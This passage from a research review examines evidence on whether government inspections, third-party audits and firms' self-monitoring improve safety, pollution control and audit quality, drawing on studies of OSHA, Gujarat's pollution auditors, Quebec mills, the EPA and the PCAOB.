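In the 2017 draft of the paper, the chance of inspection rose by 22.7 percentage points at the cut-off. An inspection reduced injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer by 1.79 per 100 full-time workers, or about 20%. This estimate scales up an implied difference of only about 0.4 injuries per 100 workers at the cut-off itself. Li and Singleton think they failed to match about 17% of inspections to the right workplace, which could inflate the effect by up to a fifth.

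The reduction appeared in the first calendar year after the inspection round. In the second and third years, the estimates were slightly positive but not significant. The study also found no significant change in total injuries, or in injuries with time off when these were considered separately.

The federal programme also had a lottery. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones it should visit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used that lottery to estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Unlike the California team, they had the lists OSHA drew from.

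The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance gave a weaker result. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries involving time off over four years. Only about 80% of them were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection was a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries. The p-value was 0.07, and the funder called the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

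Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery did not select, so the comparison group also benefited from inspections. Dividing the 3% by the difference in inspection rates (80% minus 24%) roughly corrects for this and gives about 5%. The rest of the gap presumably reflects other choices, such as how each analysis treated the timing of those later inspections and whether it covered four or five years.

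### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Workplaces | Source of injury counts | Estimated effect of an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Single-site California firms with at least 10 employees | Compensation claims | −9.4%, lasting at least five years |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces near the federal cut-off | Employers' own reports | About −20% in the first year, none detectable later |
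| Johnson and colleagues | Workplaces in the federal lottery | Employers' own reports | −9% over five years |
| Arnold Ventures, same lottery | As above | As above | −4% over four years, not quite significant |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Li and Singleton's estimate applies only to workplaces near one cut-off, and its margin of error is wide enough to include much smaller effects. Many workplaces in the comparison group, just below the cut-off, were on the secondary list, and OSHA wrote to every workplace above a much lower injury rate to warn that its rate was high. If the letter or a later inspection made the comparison group safer, the measured benefit would shrink. In the lottery, the share of passed-over workplaces that OSHA had inspected rose from 6% after one year to 28% after four (Johnson and colleagues, online appendix). A similar catch-up may partly explain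 why Li and Singleton's effect disappeared after the first year.

The effect of an inspection may also depend on when it took place. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries in manufacturing by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline.

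Inspections also prevent many more injuries at some workplaces than at others, so their average effect depends on where inspectors go. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting those workplaces. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same three researchers, urged OSHA to adopt such methods.

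The federal figures also depend on employers' own reports, and an inspected firm may report fewer injuries to avoid another visit. Li and Singleton doubt that under-reporting explains their result. Firms reported their injuries before OSHA set the cut-off, and when inspectors returned within a year, they cited very few firms for poor record-keeping, both above the cut-off (0.32%) and below it (0.35%). The California result avoids most of this problem because it is based on compensation claims.

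### Which injuries fell

*Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* (Gray and Scholz, 1991) found that injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection with a penalty, while inspections without a penalty appeared to have no effect. The penalties may have deterred firms from further violations, but managers may also have learned from the inspections, since an inspector who imposes a penalty has usually found a hazard that the managers had missed or ignored.

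Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, examined which kinds of injury fell after inspections. If firms correct only the violations an inspector cites, only injuries related to those violations should fall. If inspections prompt firms to comply with OSHA's rules in general, all kinds of injury that the rules cover should fall. If inspections draw managers' attention to safety more broadly, even injuries that no rule covers should fall.

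One study used government survey data on manufacturing plants from 1992 to 1998. For plants with fewer than 250 workers, it estimated how much each type of injury that led to time off work changed over the four years starting from an inspection that resulted in a penalty, after adjusting for changes in staffing and hours.

| Injury type | Relation to OSHA standards | Change over four years |
|---|---|---|
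| Caught in machinery or other objects | Close | −2.8%, not significant |
| Eye abrasions | Close | −3.6%, significant at the 10% level |
| Harmful exposures | Close | −4.0%, significant at the 10% level |
| Exertion, such as lifting | None | −10.4%, significant at the 5% level |
| Striking against an object | Weak | −6.4%, significant at the 5% level |

Three other types of injury did not change significantly. Exertion injuries, which made up about half of the injuries in the full sample, fell most, though OSHA had no standard for them. Injuries from machinery, for which OSHA has many standards, barely changed. Mendeloff and Gray took this as support for the attention account, but they could not rule out that inspections reduced injuries equally whether or not a standard covered them.

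At these smaller plants, eye abrasions fell by about a quarter over the four years after an inspector cited a plant for failing to provide protective equipment. Citations for unguarded machines had no visible effect on machinery injuries. Some firms therefore seem to have fixed the problems the inspector cited, and others seem to have done more than that.

Reclassification could account for part of the fall in exertion injuries. An employer can give a worker with a strained back light duties instead of sending the worker home, and the injury is then not counted among injuries with time off. Mendeloff and Gray could not rule this out. This matters less for Li and Singleton's result, because their measure counts light duties as well as time off. Many of the inspections that Mendeloff and Gray studied also followed workers' complaints, so their estimates lack the safeguard of random selection.

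### Press releases and neighbouring firms

The threat of inspection may also make uninspected workplaces safer, but the California study could not measure this effect because it compared inspected firms with uninspected ones. Any improvement that the threat caused in both groups cancelled out. The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) tested for such general deterrence using a rule about publicity. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices issued a press release about a workplace if its penalties reached a cut-off of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press but did not announce the cut-off.

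Johnson compared workplaces near those whose penalties were just large enough to make local press coverage likely with workplaces near those whose penalties were slightly smaller (for example, $41,000 and $39,000). The penalised workplaces in both groups had been through much the same inspection and punishment. Johnson's 2017 draft found that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations (a 73% fall) at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. These workplaces also had fewer accidents serious enough to prompt an inspection, so the improvement went beyond the points that inspectors check. Earlier research that Johnson cites found that inspecting a workplace reduced violations at its own later inspections by 28–48%.

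One press release was estimated to be equivalent to at least 40 extra inspections in the draft and 210 in the published version. The estimate changed so much that it is best treated as rough.

Publicity might remind firms that OSHA exists, or it might make being caught more damaging. Johnson found improvement only in areas with strong unions, where workers are better placed to demand safer conditions or higher pay after reading about a neighbouring firm's violations. A reminder should also have worked where unions are weaker, unless newspapers there gave the press releases less coverage. The pressure here seems to have come from workers, whereas in the chicken industry it seems to have come from buyers after FSIS published plants' names. The American Economic Association warns in its summary of the study that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect.

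Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, also used the federal lottery and found that inspections without publicity led to no detectable change in injuries at nearby workplaces owned by other firms. But at the inspected firms' other workplaces, the rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by 2.2% over four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region as the inspected site.

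### The firms' own safety checks

These studies used records of injuries and violations, which measure results and compliance. None observed how often firms checked their own machines, investigated near-accidents or reviewed their safety procedures. OSHA inspectors do learn something about these practices, since they typically discuss the strengths and weaknesses of an employer's safety system with its managers at the end of a visit.

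Injuries can fall whether or not a firm does more checking. A plant might fit a guard to a press, or it might start a weekly safety round. Either could produce a benefit that lasts five years, though a weekly round, unlike a guard, can lapse, as quality routines did in the drug factories that Anand, Gray and Siemsen studied. The fall in exertion injuries points slightly more towards a change in how managers ran the plant, because no OSHA standard specified what to install.

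The improvement at sister workplaces is the closest thing to evidence of a change inside the firm, because it suggests that managers responded to an inspection at another site. But from 2003, OSHA prioritized inspecting the sister workplaces of firms with a serious violation, so some may have improved because they had been inspected themselves or expected to be.

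## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and firms' own monitoring in North America

The inspectors in the chicken and workplace studies worked for government agencies, and the firms had no say in who inspected them. In many other industries, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers tested how much this matters by no longer letting about half of a group of polluting plants choose or pay their auditors.

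### The audit market before the reform

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces India's pollution laws in the state. In the mid-1990s it had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 industrial plants, according to the Harvard Kennedy School teaching case *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the Gujarat High Court tried to make up for weak inspection by requiring plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private firm.

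*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the audit system, in which each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report with recommendations to the plant and the Board.

The rules looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

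In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–300), and plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment reported paying 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow them up, but lost.

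### What the reform changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
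| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without notice |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The repeat readings, or back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew back-checks might happen but not where or when. The colleges that did the back-checks were certified only for a more polluting class of plant, so they never competed for these audits.

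In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, they scored each auditor by the average gap between the auditor's readings and the back-checks. They divided each gap by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

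Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system. They did not warn the auditors, and nobody passed the results to the Board. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended particles, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. In back-checks, 59% of plants were over it. The false readings clustered just under the limit. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. A reading just under the limit shows compliance without being implausibly low, and an auditor can write it down without paying for a measurement.

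Clustering alone does not prove fraud, because plants might clean up just enough to comply, or a regulator influenced by industry might set the limit near what most plants already emit. But the back-checks did not cluster under the limit, as they would have in either case.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings at plants in the old system met the relevant limit, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the reform, with auditors placing 39% of plants in the narrow band for suspended particles, compared with 14% in back-checks.

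Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The result therefore cannot be explained by better auditors joining the reform, or by a general Hawthorne effect, in which auditors change their behavior because they know they are in an experiment. When the comparison also uses back-checks to account for real differences in pollution, the estimate falls by about a quarter and is no longer statistically significant.

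About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, despite the threat of closure. The rate was similar in the two groups, so the reform did not achieve its results by getting more plants to file. The gain in honesty applies only to the plants that filed.

### What the plants did about their pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had filed audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Water pollutants fell by 0.30 standard deviations, an estimate significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in air pollutants was small enough to be due to chance.

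Yet the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Pollution can drop without much change in compliance when readings start far above the limit. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment after leaving the plant, biological oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down waste in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would cut that average by about 61 milligrams per litre, leaving it at more than four times the limit.

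Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues estimated the reform's effect at points across the distribution of readings, from the cleanest to the dirtiest. The effect was close to zero for the cleanest three-quarters of readings and exceeded half a standard deviation near the top, although none of these estimates was individually statistically significant. The average effect also depends on a few plants in the old system with very high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and had other samples that were also far above average.

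The Board's penalties may explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10% of the Board's responses. For readings more than 10 times the limit, they made up over 70%. The threat was real, since the Board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study. A very dirty plant therefore had much more to fear from an honest audit than a plant slightly over the limit.

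The deterrence model predicts this pattern when the expected penalty rises steeply with the size of the fault. Learning may also have contributed, because plants received the more accurate reports too, and the dirtiest plants would have had the most to learn. But managers who had been looking for a lenient auditor presumably already suspected that their plant's true readings were bad. A Hawthorne effect on plant staff fits poorly, because the difference was still there months after the auditors had left.

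Plants could also prepare for audits, since auditors in both systems arranged their visits in advance. A plant could run its filters or turn down its boiler on the day of the visit, much as polluters can cut emissions on the days when nearby air monitors are scheduled to run. The unannounced back-checks would catch some of this. If plants in the reformed system prepared more because their auditors had become honest, the audit readings would understate how much more truthful the auditors were.

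The survey measured pollution from the plants' pipes and boiler stacks, so it cannot show whether managers started to test their own waste water more often. They may have installed treatment equipment or run the equipment they already had. Duflo and colleagues put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

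### Which parts of the reform can take the credit

The experiment tested four changes together. From the start, every plant in the reformed system was assigned an auditor, who was paid centrally and at a higher rate, and whose work was back-checked. Random assignment therefore shows that the package worked, but not that changing who paid the auditors would have been enough. This distinction also matters for arguments over who should pay the outside evaluators of AI models.

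Central payment, assignment by the regulator and checks on auditors' work probably depend on each other. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can win work by being lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody checks their work, an auditor can keep the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant.

A higher fee alone would probably not have made auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The typical auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. The fee may have mattered in combination with back-checks, because an auditor caught cheating could lose well-paid work.

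Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. At that point, the pollution auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests the bonus made reports more honest. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, and the number of audit firms working in the reformed system rose from 18 to 27, so some of the jump may come from the new firms.

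The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Auditors whose readings had recently been repeated at a plant in the old system became more accurate at such plants afterwards, apparently because they realised that back-checks could now happen there too. These auditors were not randomly chosen, and Duflo and colleagues call the result tentative.

### Doubling the number of inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment that the same researchers ran with the Board at the same time. This one increased the number of government inspections and made no changes to auditing. 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that recently retired Board staff carried out the extra visits, roughly doubling inspections from two to four per plant per year. The researchers required random assignment, so the Board's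 officials could not choose where the additional inspectors went.

Inspectors cited the plants that received extra visits for more violations, but those plants improved their compliance only slightly. A 2014 working version of the paper reported no significant fall in their average emissions. It also found that the Board was no more likely to discover extreme polluters among these plants or to impose costly penalties on them.

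Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspectors were going to the wrong plants. They built a model in which officials receive an imperfect signal of how dirty each plant is and send inspectors where they expect to reduce pollution most. They then used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. They found that officials heavily targeted the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one.

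In simulations with the model, the inspections that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The Board's pattern of penalties helps explain the difference. A random visit is likely to reach a plant that is clean or moderately over the limit, and may lead to nothing worse than a letter. Officials' chosen visits are more likely to reach plants so dirty that the Board might shut them down. In the deterrence model's notation, the experiment raised *p*, the chance of being caught, mostly for plants where *F*, the cost of being caught, was small.

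The threefold advantage comes from a simulation. The experiment did not test it directly, because it added random visits to the ones officials had already chosen and never replaced one kind with the other. Extra inspections may also do less at a plant that already receives several. Still, the general point agrees with Johnson and colleagues' findings on better targeting of workplace inspections.

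J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, notes in its summary of the experiment that officials who choose which plants to inspect may act on personal goals instead of the policy, and that limits on their discretion are meant to prevent this. In Gujarat, however, the officials' knowledge of the plants seems to have been worth more than the protection that random choice offers. The researchers estimated that this knowledge was still poor and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

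Together, the experiments suggest that bad information weakened the Board's enforcement more than too few visits did. Honest audits revealed the dirtiest plants, and those plants cut their pollution. Random inspections went mostly to plants that the Board would not punish severely. But the two experiments sent different people to the plants under different rules, so they do not directly compare audits with inspections.

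### Quebec's paper mills and their monthly reports

In North America, regulators have relied more on what plants measure and report themselves. Researchers studying this self-monitoring did not assign inspections at random, so their results are correlations with statistical adjustments and deserve less weight than those from the Gujarat experiments. However, their studies examine firms' own checks more directly.

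Laplante and Rilstone (1996), in *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec*, studied the 59 mills that operated in Quebec from 1985 to 1990. Each mill had to measure its waste water and send the environment ministry a monthly report on two kinds of pollution, biological oxygen demand and suspended solids. Ministry officials took their own samples in only 54 inspections over the six years. In the main group of 46 mills, a mill had about a 1.5% chance of such an inspection in a given month.

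Mills had to do some checking to produce the monthly reports, so the share of reports they filed is a rough measure of internal quality control. Mills filed 88% of the reports they owed overall, and 96% after they had received at least one inspection. Among the 13 mills with the worst reporting records, the rates were 58% overall and 88% after an inspection.

Inspected mills may have differed from the rest in other ways. The ministry tended to inspect large mills, which have more staff to file reports, and the number of mills that had ever been inspected could only grow over time. Laplante and Rilstone adjusted for capacity and for the trend over time, and past inspections still predicted better reporting. An earlier study of American mills by Magat and Viscusi also found that inspections increased reporting, so neither result supports the idea that inspections substitute for firms' own monitoring.

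A mill that reported more often after an inspection did not necessarily monitor its waste water any better. It might already have measured the water every month but neglected to send in the figures, so the inspection improved only its disclosure. It might also have sent in figures without measuring properly, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Laplante and Rilstone looked for false reports by comparing samples that mills took during inspections, with an official present, to the figures the same mills reported for that month. For oxygen demand, the averages were almost identical, at 19.2 and 19.1. For suspended solids, the average was 8.3 with the official present and 6.7 in the mills' own reports. That gap is about 24%, but the readings varied so much that it could easily be chance. A test on 54 inspections could miss a good deal of falsification. It could also miss mills that both under-reported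 and cleaned up for the official's visit, because the two would offset each other.

A stronger reason to trust the Quebec figures somewhat is that the mills reported many violations. Of their monthly figures, 36% were over the limit for oxygen demand and 37% for suspended solids, whereas auditors in Gujarat's old system reported only 7% of plants over the limit for particles. Fraud was a serious crime in Quebec, and interviewees told the researchers that unionised workers were quick to report a mill that mishandled its waste.

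### Inspections and the threat of them

Laplante and Rilstone also asked whether inspections reduced the pollution that mills reported, and whether the threat of one was enough. In simplified form, their model is

*P = α + φP₁₂ + θ₀I + θ₁N + controls*

Here *P* is a mill's pollution in a month, *P₁₂* is its pollution a year earlier, *I* indicates whether the mill was inspected that month, and *N* is the number of inspections over the previous 12 months. The controls include region, product, capacity and a time trend. The ministry may inspect a mill because of something that also affects its pollution, so the researchers predicted the chance of an inspection from the mill's capacity, the number of earlier inspections and the date, and used that prediction to estimate the effect of *I*. They interpreted the result as the effect of the threat of inspection.

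The correction raised the estimated reduction in oxygen demand associated with each inspection in the past year from about 7% to 28%, compared with the 20% that Magat and Viscusi had found in the United States. The estimated effect of the threat of inspection was also large. Taken literally, a rise of one percentage point in the monthly chance of an inspection would cut oxygen demand by about 10%. Since the average chance was only 1.5%, such a rise would greatly increase the threat but add few visits.

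These estimates depend heavily on the method. The ministry tried to visit as many mills as possible, so a mill with several past inspections had a lower chance of another. If officials had also tended to visit dirtier mills more often, those mills would have had a lower predicted chance of inspection, and their high pollution would have looked like an effect of the weaker threat. Laplante and Rilstone report that adding past pollution did not improve their prediction of who was inspected, which makes this bias less likely.

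It is also unclear whether the mills came closer to their limits for oxygen demand. The limits rose and fell with a mill's output, and the fall in oxygen demand relative to the limit was too small to distinguish from chance. Mills may have polluted less partly because they produced less. The fall in suspended solids relative to the limit was large enough to distinguish from chance.

*The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) compared each factory's air emissions before and after an unannounced inspection, using data on about 17,200 American factories from 1987 to 2001. Emissions fell by 15% on average in the four years after an inspection, with little sign that factories moved the pollution into water or solid waste. The threat of inspection, measured by its predicted chance, had no effect of its own.

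In the raw data, the factories with the most inspections had the highest emissions, because officials targeted high emitters. Comparing each factory with itself over time avoids that problem, but another change at the time of an inspection could still distort the result. The factories again reported their own emissions.

Hanna and Oliva's result does not fit a simple deterrence account. It could reflect learning, or specific deterrence if managers took the threat seriously only after an inspector had visited. Factories responded more in industries where cutting pollution was cheap, so cost mattered under either explanation. The difference from Quebec may also come from how each study estimated the threat, which neither could observe directly.

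### Reduced penalties for firms that report themselves

A plant that finds its own violation can report it, fix it quietly or ignore it. The chicken plants had a reason not to look for contamination, because a bad result could hurt them more than not knowing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to make finding a violation less damaging through its 1995 Audit Policy. In a paper on corporate crime, Angelucci and Han list the policy alongside leniency schemes at the Department of Justice and the European Commission.

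Under the 2000 version of EPA's policy, a firm can escape the punitive part of a fine if it discovers a violation through an audit or a compliance system, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it and acts to prevent a repeat. If the firm found the violation less systematically but meets the other conditions, EPA reduces that part of the fine by 75%. EPA can still recover the money the firm saved by breaking the rule.

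Suppose that a firm has found a violation that would bring a fine of *F* if an inspector found it, which happens with probability *p*. If the firm discloses, it pays a share *r* of that fine. A firm that cares only about money discloses when

*rF < pF*, or simply *r < p*

With a 75% reduction, *r* is 0.25, so disclosure is worthwhile only if the firm thinks its chance of being caught is above 25%. With a full waiver, disclosure is worthwhile at almost any risk of inspection, ignoring the effort of disclosing and the savings that EPA can claim back. In both cases, a firm that sees no risk of inspection gains nothing by disclosing.

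*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that American facilities were more likely to disclose violations to the EPA if they had recently been through an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Inspections may prompt managers to look for violations, or only persuade them to admit ones they already knew about. Disclosure counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a facility that checks constantly and finds no violations discloses as little as one that never checks.

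### Promises of self-policing

Facilities in the Audit Policy also commit to checking their own compliance in future. Short (2008), introducing her research with Toffel on whether they keep that promise in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, noted that few such voluntary schemes had been robustly evaluated. In the 2008 version of that paper, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean records and none among those with a history of problems.

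Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Managers who volunteer for such a scheme may already have decided to run a cleaner plant, so the commitment itself may not have caused the improvement. The compliance result is also less convincing because they found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that disclosed, and fewer inspections mean fewer recorded violations even if nothing else changes. Fewer inspections are a less likely explanation for the fall in toxic releases.

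These results concern promises to check, which may not be kept. In *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that environmental self-audits by Michigan manufacturers had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. The audits could still have helped facilities correct the particular faults they found. The study could also have missed a benefit if plants that expected trouble were more likely to audit themselves.

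Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which facilities kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were less likely to. Outside scrutiny therefore went together with more effort inside the firm, which is the opposite of substitution.

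It also exposes a problem with rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections. If regulators inspect a facility less because it has promised to inspect itself, they remove one of the conditions under which facilities tend to keep that promise. The saved inspection effort may be worth the risk for facilities with clean records, since they improved even as regulators reduced their scrutiny. Neither the 2008 results nor the 2010 study gives regulators much reason to reduce inspections of facilities with poor records.

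## Inspections of audit firms and their internal reviews

In the Gujarat experiment, researchers arranged for someone to check the auditors' work. The United States has had a permanent check on financial auditors since 2002, when Congress responded to accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

A company's accounts now pass through three layers of checking. The first is the company's own financial controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. The second is an audit firm, paid by the company, which examines the accounts and, at larger companies, also tests the controls. If the firm finds a material weakness, a flaw that could let a serious error into the accounts, it must issue an adverse opinion on the controls. Third, PCAOB inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, read the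 files and interview the staff to judge whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinions. For example, when a retailer counts its stock, the auditor might recount some shelves, and an inspector might later check whether the auditor recounted enough.

Audit firms also review a sample of their own audits. These reviews are internal quality control in the strict sense, and they cover more engagements than PCAOB inspections do. PwC's *2025 Audit Quality Report* (2025) states that the firm reviewed more than 200 audits and related engagements. The PCAOB's latest inspections covered 64 audits at each of the largest firms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

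The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. It publishes the deficiencies it finds in particular audits, naming the audit firm but not the client. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) explains that the PCAOB publishes criticism of a firm's overall quality control only if the firm doesn't fix the problem within a year.

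### What changed after critical reports

By 2009 auditors were issuing far fewer adverse opinions on companies' internal controls than a few years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had tested controls properly. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines how auditors responded. The figures below come from the paper's 2015 working version and cover the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC).

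| | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse opinions on controls, all clients | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Adverse opinions on controls, clients that later restated their accounts | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Inspected audits with deficient work on controls | – | 3.8% | 32.7% |

The jump in the last row partly reflects a change in what inspectors looked for, so it does not show that auditors got worse. To get around this, DeFond and Lennox compared audit firms with each other as well as over time. In simplified form, their model of the chance of an adverse opinion is

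*chance of an adverse opinion = α₁D + α₂O + controls + year effects + firm effects*

Here *D* is the share of inspected audits with deficient work on controls in the firm's most recent PCAOB report, and *O* is the share with only other kinds of deficiency. The year effects remove anything that affected all firms at once, including the inspectors' new focus, and the firm effects remove lasting differences between firms. The remaining comparison is close to a difference-in-differences, with some firms receiving much more criticism than others.

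The study covered 13,933 opinions for 2010–2013, issued by eight firms that the PCAOB inspected annually and 94 that it inspected every three years. Firms that received more criticism of their work on controls later issued more adverse opinions. As *D* rose from 2.7% to 38.5% (the 10th and 90th percentiles), the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. For a firm with 1,000 clients, that would mean about 32 more adverse opinions. Other kinds of deficiency had no detectable effect, so the auditors seem to have responded to the specific fault inspectors found.

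Audit fees also rose after reports with more control deficiencies among the annually inspected firms. This suggests that auditors were doing more work, although 12 of 18 auditors in an earlier interview study said it was hard to pass the cost of such improvements on to clients. Smaller firms' fees did not change significantly, possibly because their clients were less willing to pay for a more thorough audit.

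The PCAOB inspects every US firm that audits public companies, so DeFond and Lennox had no uninspected firms for comparison. They could measure the effect of a critical report but not of inspection itself. Some firms' clients may also have developed weaker controls, which would have led to more criticism from inspectors and more adverse opinions later. DeFond and Lennox adjusted for each client's previous opinion, size, losses and other signs of trouble. The result also held when they compared each company only with itself, though few companies had received both kinds of opinion.

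### More accurate or only more cautious

DeFond and Lennox doubted that auditors could avoid further criticism by issuing more adverse opinions, because of what inspectors had criticised. Inspectors faulted the auditor's tests of controls in about 17% of inspected audits, but faulted the auditor's judgement of how serious a known weakness was in only about 2%. They never concluded that an auditor should have issued an adverse opinion and had not. Audit firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection also did not get better inspection results.

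DeFond and Lennox also looked at companies that later had to restate their accounts. A serious misstatement implies that the controls were weak, so these companies should have received an adverse opinion. After critical inspection reports, auditors issued more adverse opinions to such companies, and the link between adverse opinions and misstatements did not weaken.

This is evidence against indiscriminate caution, which would have spread the extra opinions evenly over sound and unsound companies. It is weaker evidence that auditors got better at distinguishing the two, because an auditor who lowered the threshold for issuing such opinions to every client would also catch more companies with misstated accounts. The study's averages also imply that auditors still missed most of these companies, with about 93% of the opinions given to companies that later restated their accounts being clean.

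*Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals*, a later working paper, found a similar pattern after a very different kind of enforcement. After being penalised over staff who cheated in exams, firms also issued more adverse opinions to clients that later restated their accounts, and charged higher fees. Because a penalty for cheating gives a firm no information about how to test a client's controls, this response looks more like deterrence, or a general rise in attention to quality, than learning about a particular fault.

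### After a finding and after a pass

PCAOB data on individual audits show effort inside the firms in more detail. Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* uses confidential records that he obtained while working at the PCAOB. The records cover inspections from 2003 to 2013 and, for the eight largest firms, the hours that staff of each rank worked on each audit from 2008.

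Kellogg Insight reports that when PCAOB inspectors found a deficiency in an audit, the team's hours on that client rose by 9% the next year relative to uninspected audits. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Two years after the finding, the client was less likely to restate its accounts. Quality improved most when the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's overall quality control.

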